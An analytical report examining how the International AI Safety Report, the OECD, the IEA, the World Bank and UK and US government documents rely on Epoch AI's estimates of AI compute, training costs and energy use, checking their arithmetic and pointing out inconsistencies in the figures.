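The International AI Safety Report concludes that energy will probably not prevent compute from growing this decade, because American supply can support training runs of about 10 gigawatts. Its own range for 2030 goes up to 16 gigawatts, so the conclusion holds for the lower part of the range but is untested for the rest.

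The claim about chip ownership is better supported. According to Epoch AI's later data, five large cloud and internet firms held about 71% of the world's AI chips in late 2025, an average of 14% each, which is within the range of 10–40%. But the claim is loosely worded, since most leading AI developers rent their chips.

### Figures from other organisations

The forecasts of capability rely on METR's work as heavily as the forecasts of compute rely on Epoch AI's. METR gave AI agents 170 research and software tasks, from quick bug fixes to work that takes people days, and measured the longest tasks, by the time people need for them, that agents could complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the limit rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about 30 minutes in 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. At a 50% success rate, the limit was about two and a half hours.

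Bengio and colleagues extend the 80% trend to tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, and this time their projections match the trend. Starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025, it reaches about five hours at the end of 2027 and 58 hours, or about seven working days, at the start of 2030. They also give more caveats here than for compute, noting that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses and that the test tasks leave out the incomplete information and shared work of real projects.

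The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys add expert opinion where trends are a poor guide, such as on electricity use and self-driving cars. Some of its forecasts still depend on Epoch AI, because the institute's experts were predicting scores on FrontierMath, a test Epoch AI created. Readers can compare these predictions with Epoch AI's published results.

The International Energy Agency's projection for 2026 is an independent check, but it seems to be the less reliable number. It is about equal to the electricity use of Austria or Finland, which each use roughly 70 to 85 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 8 to 10 gigawatts. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, using Epoch AI's data, puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Even at half capacity, those data centres would use more than the agency projected for 2026. Alex de Vries-Gao's separate estimate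 for the end of 2024, 9.4 gigawatts, had already reached the agency's level, although it measures capacity and not average use. The agency made its projection in early 2024, before much of the building boom.

### Earlier editions

Every edition of the report has had a writer from Epoch AI. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out six months after the Bletchley summit. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was the first full edition.

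| Edition | Experts involved | Size of writing group | Members from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | 75 | 16 | Tamay Besiroglu |
| January 2025 | 96 | 28 | Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho |
| February 2026 | More than 100 | 24, plus lead and core writers | Anson Ho |

Since its interim edition, the report has also covered the topics for which it relies on Epoch AI. The interim edition had a section on recent trends in compute, data and algorithms, followed by one on whether developers would keep increasing their resources. The January 2025 edition had a section called "Capabilities in coming years", which the 2026 edition replaced with one specifically about 2030.

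Bengio et al. finished the January 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Of the 26 Epoch AI entries in the 2026 edition, ten date from 2024 or earlier and sixteen from 2025. The older entries include the sources with fixed dates for the growth of compute, algorithmic efficiency and data, as well as the study of whether growth can continue. The newer entries cover Grok 4's cost, GPT-5's compute, data centres, power and company revenue. The 2026 edition therefore has recent evidence on how large AI development has become, but its evidence on how fast it is growing is mostly old, apart from the live page of trends.

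The report now takes its benchmark scores from fewer sources. In a note about o3, which OpenAI announced after the earlier edition was written, Bengio charted scores on several difficult tests and credited nine publications, two from Epoch AI and the others from OpenAI, Anthropic and the creators of other tests. The equivalent chart in the 2026 edition credits only Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub, a page that collects results. Relying on one organisation's collection makes the scores easier to compare, but a mistake on the hub would go straight into the chart.

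The 2026 edition is narrower than the earlier two, which both had sections on environmental harm and the global divide in AI research. Bengio and colleagues left out environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Energy now appears mainly as something that could slow AI development.

### Writers and reviewers

Anson Ho, the only person from Epoch AI in the 2026 writing group, co-wrote five of the 26 Epoch AI entries. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director and an informal reviewer, co-wrote seven, including all four signed works behind the claims about growth and its limits. Jean-Stanislas Denain, another informal reviewer, co-wrote two. The list of informal reviewers doesn't include employers, so a reader would have to know who Sevilla is to notice the link.

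Other members of the team had worked with Epoch AI or its data:

- Nestor Maslej, one of four core writers, is the first-named author of the 2025 AI Index and a co-author of Epoch AI's paper on training costs.
- Philip Fox, another core writer, co-wrote the German study of data centres that "relied heavily" on Epoch AI's data. So did Daniel Privitera, who advised Bengio during the planning phase and was lead writer of the first two editions.
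- Tom Davidson, a member of the writing group from the research organisation Forethought, is the first-named author of a 2023 Epoch AI paper.

The UK AI Security Institute also provides part of the secretariat, and Epoch AI did consulting work for the institute in 2025. Nothing suggests that this work concerned the Safety Report.

These links are hard to avoid, because few people study the inputs to AI development closely and an assessment without any of them would probably be worse. Ho was also well placed to stop other writers from misreading Epoch AI's work. The report handles disclosure less well. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside every reference from an AI company so that readers can allow for its interests. Epoch AI's entries have no asterisk because it is a nonprofit, and no other symbol marks works by contributors to the edition.

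Outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the report. A full draft then went to the panel of government nominees, to senior advisers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, and to about 30 civil society groups and 18 companies. The writers considered the comments and made changes "where appropriate", so no government could veto a figure or insist on one.

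Reviewers like these are good at catching overstatement, missing viewpoints and claims that contradict their own expertise. They are less likely to check numbers against one another across a long document, and they missed the mismatched compute figures. Simple arithmetic would have revealed that error and the one about algorithmic efficiency. A reviewer who follows a reference and finds the number there usually stops checking, especially when the source is well known and someone who works there helped with the draft.

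Most reviewers could not have checked the estimates themselves. A government nominee, for example, has no way of knowing how many chips trained GPT-4. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which know their own figures. They may have stayed silent because Epoch AI's estimates were roughly right, because they didn't want to reveal a secret by correcting them, or because nobody checked. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that the estimates are accurate. xAI, whose Grok 4 is the basis of the $500 million figure, is not on the list of reviewers.

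The United States is also missing from the 2026 edition's list of countries on its expert panel. Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce served on the panel for Bengio's interim edition and the next one. Most of the companies whose compute Epoch AI estimates are American, so a Commerce official was probably the nominee best placed to question the numbers.

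## The OECD and other intergovernmental bodies

The Safety Report's four scenarios for 2030 come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy body of 38 mostly rich countries. Unlike most institutions that use Epoch AI's figures, the OECD also measures AI compute itself. It started because governments had almost no data on AI compute. The central finding of its *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), which an OECD committee approved in December 2022, was that no country had sufficient data on its national AI compute capacity. Two of the three co-chairs of the expert group behind it came from Nvidia and Anthropic, which hold some of the missing data.

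The OECD already relied on outside sources for the growth of compute. It cited OpenAI's 2018 analysis and a 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues for its statement that the computation needed to train modern systems had grown by a factor of hundreds of thousands since 2012. This is consistent with the fourfold annual growth in the 2022 paper, which would multiply compute by about 260,000 in nine years. The OECD mistakenly gave the unit as operations per second instead of total operations.

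### Counting what anyone can rent

Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out the OECD's own method in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*. They count cloud regions, the areas in which a company such as Amazon or Google rents out computing power from its data centres. They use the providers' public websites and customer interfaces to record which types of AI chip a customer can rent in each region. The method covers nine providers that together account for over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services.

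A smaller pilot in 2023 covered six providers and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, a summary for policymakers. Thirteen OECD members had rentable chips suited to training advanced models, and four more had chips suited only to running them. The other 21 members had no public cloud compute for AI from those six companies.

The OECD has since automated the collection with software that queries each provider's system for what it offers in every availability zone, a smaller unit than a region. The automated version covers seven providers so far, and the OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. The software sorts chips into four tiers, from those that can train models to those that are no use for AI, and gives each zone the tier of its best chip.

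A zone with a few A100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, therefore ranks the same as a zone with 100,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. The OECD acknowledges this limitation, which arises because providers don't disclose chip quantities through these systems. Its country shares also need careful reading because they don't reflect quantity. Each is the share of a country's own zones that fall in a given tier, so a country with a single well-equipped zone scores 100%. Google's third-generation TPU also appears by mistake in both the first and second tiers.

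The method leaves out private clusters and government machines, partly because they are harder to observe. It therefore misses the Memphis cluster on which xAI trained its models and Jupiter, which accounts for most of Germany's documented AI capacity. A university can use the OECD's data to find out whether it could rent a modern chip without sending its work abroad. The data don't show even roughly how many such chips a country has, so a minister who wants to know that needs another source, most obviously Epoch AI. The two datasets hardly overlap, so neither is much use for checking the other.

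The OECD takes these cloud figures entirely from the providers' systems, not from Epoch AI. Lehdonvirta and colleagues intended them for use in the OECD.AI Index, a measure of national AI capabilities that the OECD (2026) published in February. The OECD also displays data from partner institutions, and it cautions on its *AI Compute* page that their sources and methods may differ from those in its own research.

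### What the OECD borrows

The OECD depends on Epoch AI much more when it looks ahead. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, using evidence up to October 2025. Twelve of their 155 references (8%) are works by Epoch AI or its staff, and so are the sources of three of their seven charts. Another three charts use research by METR, which also supplied the Safety Report's forecasts of capability. Thirteen quantitative claims rest on Epoch AI's work alone:

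| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010 | Model database |
| Their parameters have grown 2.4-fold a year | Model database |
| Their training data have grown 2.6-fold a year | Model database |
| The cost of training compute rose 2.8-fold a year from 2015 to 2024 | Model database |
| The power used for training rose 2.3-fold a year from 2011 to 2025 | Model database |
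| The compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023 | Paper, 2024 |
| Greater scale produced 60–95% of performance gains over that period | Same paper |
| One invention, the transformer, produced more than 10% of the efficiency gains | Same paper |
| Training runs could use 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030 | Study of limits to scaling, 2024 |
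| Such runs could need about 6 gigawatts | Same study |
| Fast growth in the compute used to train models to reason will hit a limit in 2026 | Newsletter essay, 2025 |
| Hardware performance per dollar improves about 30% a year | Data Insight, 2024 |
| AI's score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 20% in a year | Benchmarking Hub |

A reader would have trouble seeing this reliance on Epoch AI, because only two of the twelve works appear under its name. The other ten appear under their writers' names, such as Owen, Rahman, You, and Ho and Berg, so they look like the work of many separate groups. None of the three charts has Epoch AI's name in its source line. The note under one chart includes the phrase "the four constraints we consider", where "we" must mean Epoch AI's researchers, because the OECD's text discusses only three of the constraints.

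For the five growth rates from the model database, Hobbs and colleagues, like the Safety Report, cite a live page dated only by year, though they give the exact day for a chatbot leaderboard. The missing date matters for their figure of 2.8-fold annual growth in training costs. The Council of Economic Advisers, also using Epoch AI, put that growth at 2.4- to 2.5-fold a year, and over five years the 2.8-fold rate leads to costs roughly twice as high.

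The rates in the first three rows can all be right, though they also seem to conflict. With parameters growing 2.4-fold a year and training data 2.6-fold, compute would grow about 6-fold a year, not 4-fold, if models always did the same amount of arithmetic per parameter for each item of data. But today's language models do far less than the image models of the early 2010s, which used each parameter many times on every picture and went through the same pictures dozens of times.

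The claim about reasoning contains a mistake. Hobbs and colleagues write that compute for reasoning training is currently growing tenfold a year. But according to the note under their own chart, the trend comes from a tenfold increase between two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, released four months apart. At that pace, compute would grow a thousandfold a year. The difference affects when the limit arrives. If reasoning training used a hundredth of the compute in the largest runs, and those runs kept growing fourfold a year, reasoning would catch up in about ten months at the faster rate and in five years at the slower one. Only the faster rate fits the OECD's date of 2026. Even that rate is a projection from one company's statement about one pair of models, and it is labelled illustrative in the chart's note.

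The OECD's paper is more careful about total compute than the Safety Report. It gives one figure for 2030, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, while the Safety Report gives three inconsistent ones. The OECD's paper also warns that nobody has attempted training runs of this size and that investors may not pay for them.

### One study under two official names

The Safety Report and the OECD's paper appeared in the same month, and both conclude that developers can keep increasing compute until about 2030. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because both rely on Epoch AI's 2024 study of limits to scaling, by Sevilla and colleagues. The Safety Report cites the study for its own forecast and again, along with a second Epoch AI source, in its summary of the OECD's "progress continues" scenario. Someone who reads both documents therefore sees the conclusion three times and may not notice that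 it has one origin.

Agreement between sources is good evidence only when their errors are independent. If a study of this kind has a one in five chance of being badly wrong, two unrelated studies would both be badly wrong one time in 25, but two reports that copy the same study would both be badly wrong one time in five.

The people involved also overlapped. Hobbs and colleagues thank five members of the Safety Report's writing team, and the nine experts they interviewed included Bengio and someone from the UK AI Security Institute, which helps to run the Safety Report. Hobbs and colleagues name no contributors from Epoch AI.

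The interviews give the scenarios some support that did not come from Epoch AI. Most of the experts expected performance in 2030 to fall between the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, and all of them thought a wide range plausible. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, so an error of a factor of two in compute would not change their broad conclusion. A serious error in the 2024 study would weaken it more, because their first argument for continued progress is that there is room to keep scaling. Their argument that algorithms will keep improving relies partly on the 2024 paper in the table, which Epoch AI's staff also co-wrote.

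### OECD work without Epoch AI

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief on competition, cites no Epoch AI work. It takes model prices and quality from the testing company Artificial Analysis, investment data from the financial data firm Preqin, and data centre capacity from the International Energy Agency. It also uses an OECD database of models and providers. The brief doesn't cite Epoch AI even when it estimates what countries invest in training frontier models, a subject on which Epoch AI is the usual source.

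Estimates of how fast language model prices are falling can vary widely with the data source. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. The Council of Economic Advisers, citing Epoch AI, reported that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score on a test, while the OECD's index covers the language models on the market and adjusts for their quality. Epoch AI's figures are useful for seeing how cheap an old capability has become, but the OECD's index is probably the better guide for a business choosing among current models.

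Hobbs and colleagues used a third figure from the 2025 AI Index, which reported that the cost of matching GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, on one test fell 280-fold in two years.

### The International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published its main study of AI, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025. The chapter *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* includes a chart titled "Notable AI model training compute, 2014-2024". The chart probably uses Epoch AI's data, because the category (notable models) and the measure (training compute) are both Epoch AI's. The chart gives background on why AI has advanced, and the IEA's electricity estimates don't depend on it.

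Those estimates also have weaknesses. In an extract republished by the energy news site REGlobal, the IEA describes reporting on data centres' electricity use as limited and the uncertainty as substantial. The agency has also begun to collect its own evidence. Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* uses satellites to track projects that plan to generate their own power from gas.

The agency's satellite data provide an outside check on Epoch AI's figures. According to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, the agency found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres had more than tripled in 18 months, which is equivalent to at least doubling each year. The AI Index's figures, which use Epoch AI's chip data, rise 2.2-fold in a year, from 13.5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 29.6 a year later. The periods don't match exactly,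 and Epoch AI's data for the last quarter were incomplete. But estimates from satellite images and chip sales are unlikely to share the same mistakes, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between the OECD and the Safety Report.

A second comparison fits Epoch AI's figures less well. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts growth in the electricity use of all data centres at 17% in 2025. Eco-Business reports a total of 485 terawatt-hours for that year, which implies an increase of about 70 terawatt-hours, or 8 gigawatts on average. If the AI chips added during 2025 had arrived evenly through the year and run at full rated power, they alone would have used about that much, and the chips from late 2024 would have added more. Many chips must therefore have run well below that power or waited for installation, unless Epoch AI's conversion from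 chip power to system power is too high. De Vries-Gao's lower conversion factor also suggests that it is too high.

### The World Bank

The count of notable models matters more directly to the World Bank, because the bank advises the countries that hardly appear in it. The bank's *AI for Development* (2025) credits the United States with 62% of the notable AI models "ever created". It lists China (13%), India (0.2%) and Argentina (0.1%) as the only middle-income countries that create any.

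The percentages suggest that the source is Epoch AI's list. If India's share represents two models and Argentina's represents one, the full list would have about 800 to 1,300 models. Epoch AI's list of notable models had 897 in early 2025, and a South Korean count based on its data put the total at 948 that November. Epoch AI describes the list as non-exhaustive, so it can't support a claim about every notable model ever made.

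The claim also does not match an earlier count from the same list. Stanford's 2024 edition credited Egypt, a middle-income country, with two notable models from 2023. The World Bank may assign joint papers to countries differently, or Epoch AI may have changed its entries. Either could remove a country with only two models from the group of countries that create notable AI.

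## UK and US government reports

National governments can base budgets on estimates, so how officials use Epoch AI's figures matters as well as how often they cite them. Some figures are background, and a document would reach the same conclusions without them. Others give the size or speed of a trend. A few support a recommendation that should change if the figure were different.

Three of the main British documents come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is an independent review that Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote for ministers. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) is the government's plan for spending on public computing, and the *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025) presents the evidence for it. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, published a fourth, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.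 The table also includes the Council of Economic Advisers' report of January 2026.

| Document | References to Epoch AI | Sole-source claims | Use of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan | None in its 19 notes | None | One growth rate, probably Epoch AI's, supports a recommendation |
| Compute Roadmap | None for its main forecast | None | Background |
| Compute Evidence Annex | 10 of 118 notes, and 8 more that list it among several inputs | 8 | Mostly the size of trends |
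| Frontier AI Trends Report | A chart caption | None | Background |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 13 of the first 123 footnotes | 6 | The size of trends |

Counting references would rank the Action Plan last, yet it contains the figure with the most money behind it.

### From a growth rate to a supercomputing target

Clifford recommended that the government expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, by at least 20 times by 2030. A footnote reads, "Assumes compute requirements continue to grow at 4x per year," but he named no source. The likely source is Epoch AI, which had found that training compute grew fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022. Its *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended a baseline of 4- to 5-fold annual growth for the future, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

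| Stage | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Training compute of notable and frontier models grows 4- to 5-fold a year | |
| Clifford, January 2025 | "Compute requirements" grow fourfold a year | The range, the source and the condition disappeared, and training runs became requirements in general |
| Government response | Expand capacity 20-fold "as compute needs grow" | The rate disappeared |
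| Roadmap, July 2025 | Expand from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" for over £1 billion | The target became a capacity and a budget |

In its response, also called the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the UK government described the expansion as "critical if the UK is to keep pace".

The 20-fold target does not follow from the assumption of fourfold annual growth. At that rate, requirements would rise about 1,000-fold in five years, and the expansion would cover only the first 26 months. Clifford argued that Britain had to "run to stand still", but on his assumption the public machines would fall behind by a factor of about 50. Later in the plan he used a faster rate, again without a source. He wrote that frontier models in 2024 used 10,000 times the compute of those in 2019, which is 6.3-fold growth a year, and that growth would probably be similar by 2029.

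Twenty could still be a sensible number, since a public research computer doesn't have to match the largest companies. DSIT's annex makes it possible to work out roughly what the money would buy. It equates 6.1 gigawatts with 12,000 exaFLOPS and assumes 1 kilowatt per GPU, which implies about 2,000 trillion operations per second for each GPU. This is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. On that basis, 420 exaFLOPS is about 212,000 H100-equivalents. Running in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 70 days. (Chipmakers sometimes advertise a speed twice as high, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zero. If DSIT used that convention, the run would take 140 days.)

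The whole resource could therefore match in 2030 a training run that one company did in 2025. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4, they would use about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the start of 2030, about 350 times what the public machines could do in 100 days. The public machines might be enough for academic research, but they are not keeping pace with the largest runs.

Clifford's second footnote affects the cost more. He assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on GPUs would buy eight times as much computing power, an increase of 52% a year. Epoch AI's estimate, which the OECD uses, is about 30% a year, or 3.7-fold over five years. At that rate, a 20-fold expansion would cost 5.4 times as much as the original machines, rather than 2.5 times. He was still right that the cost would rise by much less than 20-fold.

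### A second reason for the same target

Six months after Clifford's report, DSIT gave a different reason for the target. According to the annex, public sector demand could require an additional 420 exaFLOPS by 2030, and this surge "underpins" the 20-fold expansion. That figure matches the Roadmap's target (20 times 21). But the annex attributes the demand mainly to healthcare services running trained models, while Clifford wanted the machines for research and for training new models. Since the reason changed but the target didn't, officials seem to have used the forecast to support a number they had already accepted.

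The forecast is also inconsistent. In its medium scenario, DSIT expects public sector demand to double from 0.1 gigawatts now to 0.2 in 2030. Elsewhere it describes a rise of up to 22-fold in a high scenario. A 22-fold rise that adds 420 exaFLOPS must start from 20, which is almost exactly the capacity of the existing public machines, so the larger figure seems to compare future demand with present supply.

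The consultancy McKinsey made this forecast, and DSIT's note lists ten inputs, including Epoch AI, OpenAI, Nvidia's specification sheets, expert interviews and *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The sentence that links the forecast to the target cites only McKinsey's own model. Readers cannot tell which of Epoch AI's numbers the forecast used or how an error in one of them would affect it.

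The Roadmap adds a forecast that demand for compute at the frontier "is set to increase 10,000 times by the end of the decade". The forecast has no footnote, even in DSIT's print version. The number could come from Clifford's projection or from Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling, whose 10,000-fold figure starts from GPT-4. If the study is the source, DSIT left out both the starting point and the uncertainty. GPT-4 was more than two years old when the Roadmap came out, so some of that growth had already happened.

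Counting from July 2025, a 10,000-fold increase would require 7.7-fold annual growth if the decade ends in 2029 and 5.3-fold if it ends in 2030. Only the second rate falls within Epoch AI's interval of 4- to 6-fold for frontier language models, so whether the forecast fits that interval depends on which year DSIT meant. The budget doesn't seem to depend on the forecast, though, and the Roadmap's case would be the same without it.

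### The evidence behind the Roadmap

DSIT cites Epoch AI openly in the annex. Nine notes link to the organisation's website, seven of them in a short passage on global trends, and a tenth links to the paper on training costs that Epoch AI's staff wrote with Stanford's team. Eight quantitative claims have no source other than Epoch AI's work.

| Claim | Cited work | How DSIT presented it |
|---|---|---|
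| Developers released 165 large-scale models in 2024, up from 30 in 2022 | List of large models | As a count of all releases |
| Training datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year since 2010 | Data Insight | Without an interval |
| Chip performance improves 31% a year and doubles about every 2.2 years | Hardware database | Without an interval |
| The cost of training has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2016 | Live page of trends | Without an interval, for "AI models" in general |
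| Training GPT-4 took 10 to 100 megawatts | Model database | As an estimate, with a wide range |
| Gemini Ultra needed 35 megawatts, and future models could need gigawatts by 2029 | Paper on training costs | With "reportedly" and "could" |
| A query with 10,000 tokens of input uses about 2.5 watt-hours | Newsletter essay | As an estimate, naming Epoch AI |
| Energy use per ChatGPT prompt has fallen tenfold since 2023 | Same essay | As a fact |

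DSIT was more careful about access dates than the OECD or the Safety Report. Four of its notes give July 2025, so a later reader can tell why the numbers on the page have changed.

The first claim opens the annex's executive summary. Its threshold for a large model is 100,000 exaFLOP, or 10²³ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much. A fixed threshold gets easier to pass as chip prices fall, which partly explains a rising count. The count also depends on how many models Epoch AI's staff had found by July 2025. The figure is adequate as background, but "165 known models" would have been more accurate.

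The chip claim is inconsistent, because something that improves 31% a year takes 2.6 years to double. The cost claim is broader than the evidence. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* reports 2.4-fold annual growth, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, for the most compute-intensive models, which are a minority of AI models. DSIT's figure of 2.6-fold is inside that interval.

The two energy claims come from one essay, but DSIT presented the figure for a long query as Epoch AI's estimate and the comparison over time as a measured fall. OpenAI knows how much electricity ChatGPT uses, but outsiders can only estimate it. A tenfold gap between an older estimate and a newer one could reflect a more efficient service, a mistake in the older estimate, or both.

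DSIT also cites Epoch AI's GATE model to support its statement that demand is shifting from training AI models to running them. GATE simulates how investment in AI could affect the whole economy. Epoch AI says the model still needs to be calibrated with real-world data, so it can illustrate such a shift but isn't evidence that one is happening.

The review's method may explain some of these choices. DSIT's staff gave the same research questions to Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and EPPI Reviewer, then cross-checked and merged the results. Tools like these favour material that is free and easy to find online. Epoch AI is one of the stronger sources in their results, which also include company blogs and GeeksforGeeks, a programming tutorial site.

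### Where another source did worse

DSIT did not use Epoch AI's figure for the growth of training compute, the most important trend in the annex. It wrote that compute "has been rising seven times faster than Moore's Law", the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It cited a 2019 news article about OpenAI's early estimate that compute doubled every 3.4 months. Epoch AI later estimated a doubling time of about six months, which is only four times faster than Moore's Law. DSIT therefore assumed different growth rates in two documents published six months apart, fourfold a year in one and more than elevenfold in the other.

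A larger error concerns the cost of training GPT-4 in Britain, which the annex puts at about £9.5 billion. Its notes credit a Forbes article, Epoch AI, a McKinsey model and a press search. In the calculation they describe, the analysts assumed that GPT-4 cost £32 million to train, which is close to what Epoch AI's method gives, and added the cost of running a 1-gigawatt data centre for a year, at £9.50 per watt in London. The running cost makes up more than 99% of the total.

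According to the annex, training GPT-4 took between 10 and 100 megawatts, well under a gigawatt. Epoch AI's data imply that it took about 95 days on 25,000 chips. With 20 megawatts for the chips, servers and cooling, the operating cost in London would be about £49 million. Choosing Britain over Virginia would add about £6 million, not the £1 billion that DSIT reports. Britain would still be about 13% more expensive per watt, so the conclusion that it is a less attractive place to train models holds, but the disadvantage is much smaller than reported.

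The mistake came from how others used Epoch AI's numbers, which were adequate here. Anyone who checked the £32 million figure against Epoch AI's website would have found a reasonable match and might have trusted the rest.

### Figures that the government commissioned

The annex relies far more on McKinsey than on Epoch AI. McKinsey's model supplies the estimates of Britain's current data centre capacity, its future demand and the gap between supply and demand. DSIT says several times that the projections are preliminary and not an agreed government forecast. Many of the notes cite only "internal" McKinsey analysis, so outsiders cannot reproduce the calculations as they can with Epoch AI's spreadsheets.

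DSIT's headline warning of a 5-gigawatt gap by 2030 combines McKinsey's expected supply of 3.3 gigawatts with the highest demand scenario of 8.5 gigawatts. An appendix gives McKinsey's expected gap as 3 gigawatts, based on the same supply and demand of 6.3 gigawatts.

The department had official data on other topics. The Office for National Statistics supplied the share of businesses using AI, and the government's energy department supplied emission factors for electricity. DSIT and McKinsey used the Top500 list for supercomputers.

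The worst figure in the original annex came from the department's own environmental model. In July 2025, DSIT estimated that AI computing in Britain would emit between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of CO₂ by 2035, below 0.05% of the national total. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* divided the upper figure by the electricity that 11.2 gigawatts of AI data centres would use. The result was less than 2 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, while the government's aim for 2030 was 50.

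In April 2026, DSIT replaced the estimate with a range of 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9–3.4% of projected national emissions. The upper end averages about 12 million tonnes a year, nearly 90 times the old maximum for 2035. Bambridge (2026), in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, reported renewed concern among members of parliament and campaigners.

DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), which lists the corrections, attributes the change to new analysis and says that the department keeps its work under routine review. The revised text introduces a new problem by projecting that AI computing will use 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. Even the lower figure is many times what the UK uses in a year. The accompanying chart is in millions of cubic metres, so "trillion" should probably be "billion".

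The review left the Epoch AI figures unchanged. The count of 165 models still dates from July 2025, and the claim about ChatGPT's energy use still introduces the emissions estimate. DSIT's description of the environmental model does not list the claim as an input, so it appears to be background, though its position suggests that it helps explain the estimate.

### Testing models directly

The AI Security Institute needs outside estimates much less because it can test the models itself. Its report draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The institute also found that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months.

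One chart shows how far conversations with AI models shifted people's political views, with the models' training compute on the horizontal axis. The institute used Epoch AI's estimates for the commercial models, whose true compute is unknown. It found that larger models were more persuasive among both open and commercial systems.

Random errors in Epoch AI's compute estimates would tend to hide a link between compute and persuasiveness, because they scatter the points sideways and flatten the fitted line. Estimates based on benchmark scores would be a greater problem. If any were used, compute would partly stand for general ability, and the chart would show that more capable models are more persuasive, which is a different finding. The trend among open models is less affected. The institute also found that additional training aimed at persuasion mattered more than size, so its main conclusion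 does not depend on Epoch AI.

The institute published two estimates of the gap between open and closed models, four months using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis and eight months using data from METR. It suggested that the estimates may differ because developers of open models prepare more heavily for well-known tests, or because their models are weaker at long tasks.

Outsiders can't repeat the institute's in-house tests, because it doesn't name the models behind its results and withholds the details of its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse. It does report standard errors and ten attempts per task in most cases. Epoch AI's estimates are less direct, but anyone can look up an entry and dispute it.

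### The same trends in London and Washington

The Council of Economic Advisers relies on Epoch AI about as much as DSIT's annex does, but cites it more visibly, in the source lines of its charts. Its report describes the state of AI, as does the Federal Reserve note that used the same 74 percent figure. Epoch AI is the only source for six of the report's claims, but none of them determines the size of a programme in the way that Clifford's growth rate seems to.

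The table compares annual growth rates in five official publications, two of them from DSIT. Every figure except the annex's rate for compute comes, or probably comes, from Epoch AI. A dash means the document makes no claim about the trend that rests on a single source.

| Trend | DSIT | Council of Economic Advisers | OECD | Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4-fold (Action Plan), over 11-fold (annex) | 4-fold | Over 4-fold | 5-fold |
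| Training cost | 2.6-fold | 2.4- to 2.5-fold | 2.8-fold | – |
| Training data | 3.7-fold | – | 2.6-fold | 2.5-fold |

The growth rate for training data in Britain's annex implies an increase of about 690-fold over five years, while the rate in the Safety Report implies 98-fold. Both rates come from Epoch AI's website, which has published different rates on different pages for different periods and groups of models. Officials have chosen among them without explaining why, so someone comparing these documents might wrongly conclude that the governments disagree.

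The Council's own report contains a similar mismatch. It gives fourfold annual growth in training compute since 2010 and a rise of more than a billionfold since 2012. Fourfold annual growth for 13 years multiplies compute by about 67 million, while a billionfold rise would need nearly fivefold growth each year. Both figures can be correct, because the first is a trend fitted to all notable models and the second probably compares the largest models at the start and end of the period, but neither should be used to calculate the other.

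### Briefings

According to Epoch AI's impact report, its staff also directly briefed the UK's AI directorate, Capitol Hill staff, and members of Congress at an Aspen Institute conference on AI in 2025. They also took part in the first meeting of DSIT's AI Energy Council, which the Roadmap describes as part of the government's response to AI's demand for electricity. Epoch AI lists this work as unpaid and separate from its consultancy for governments.

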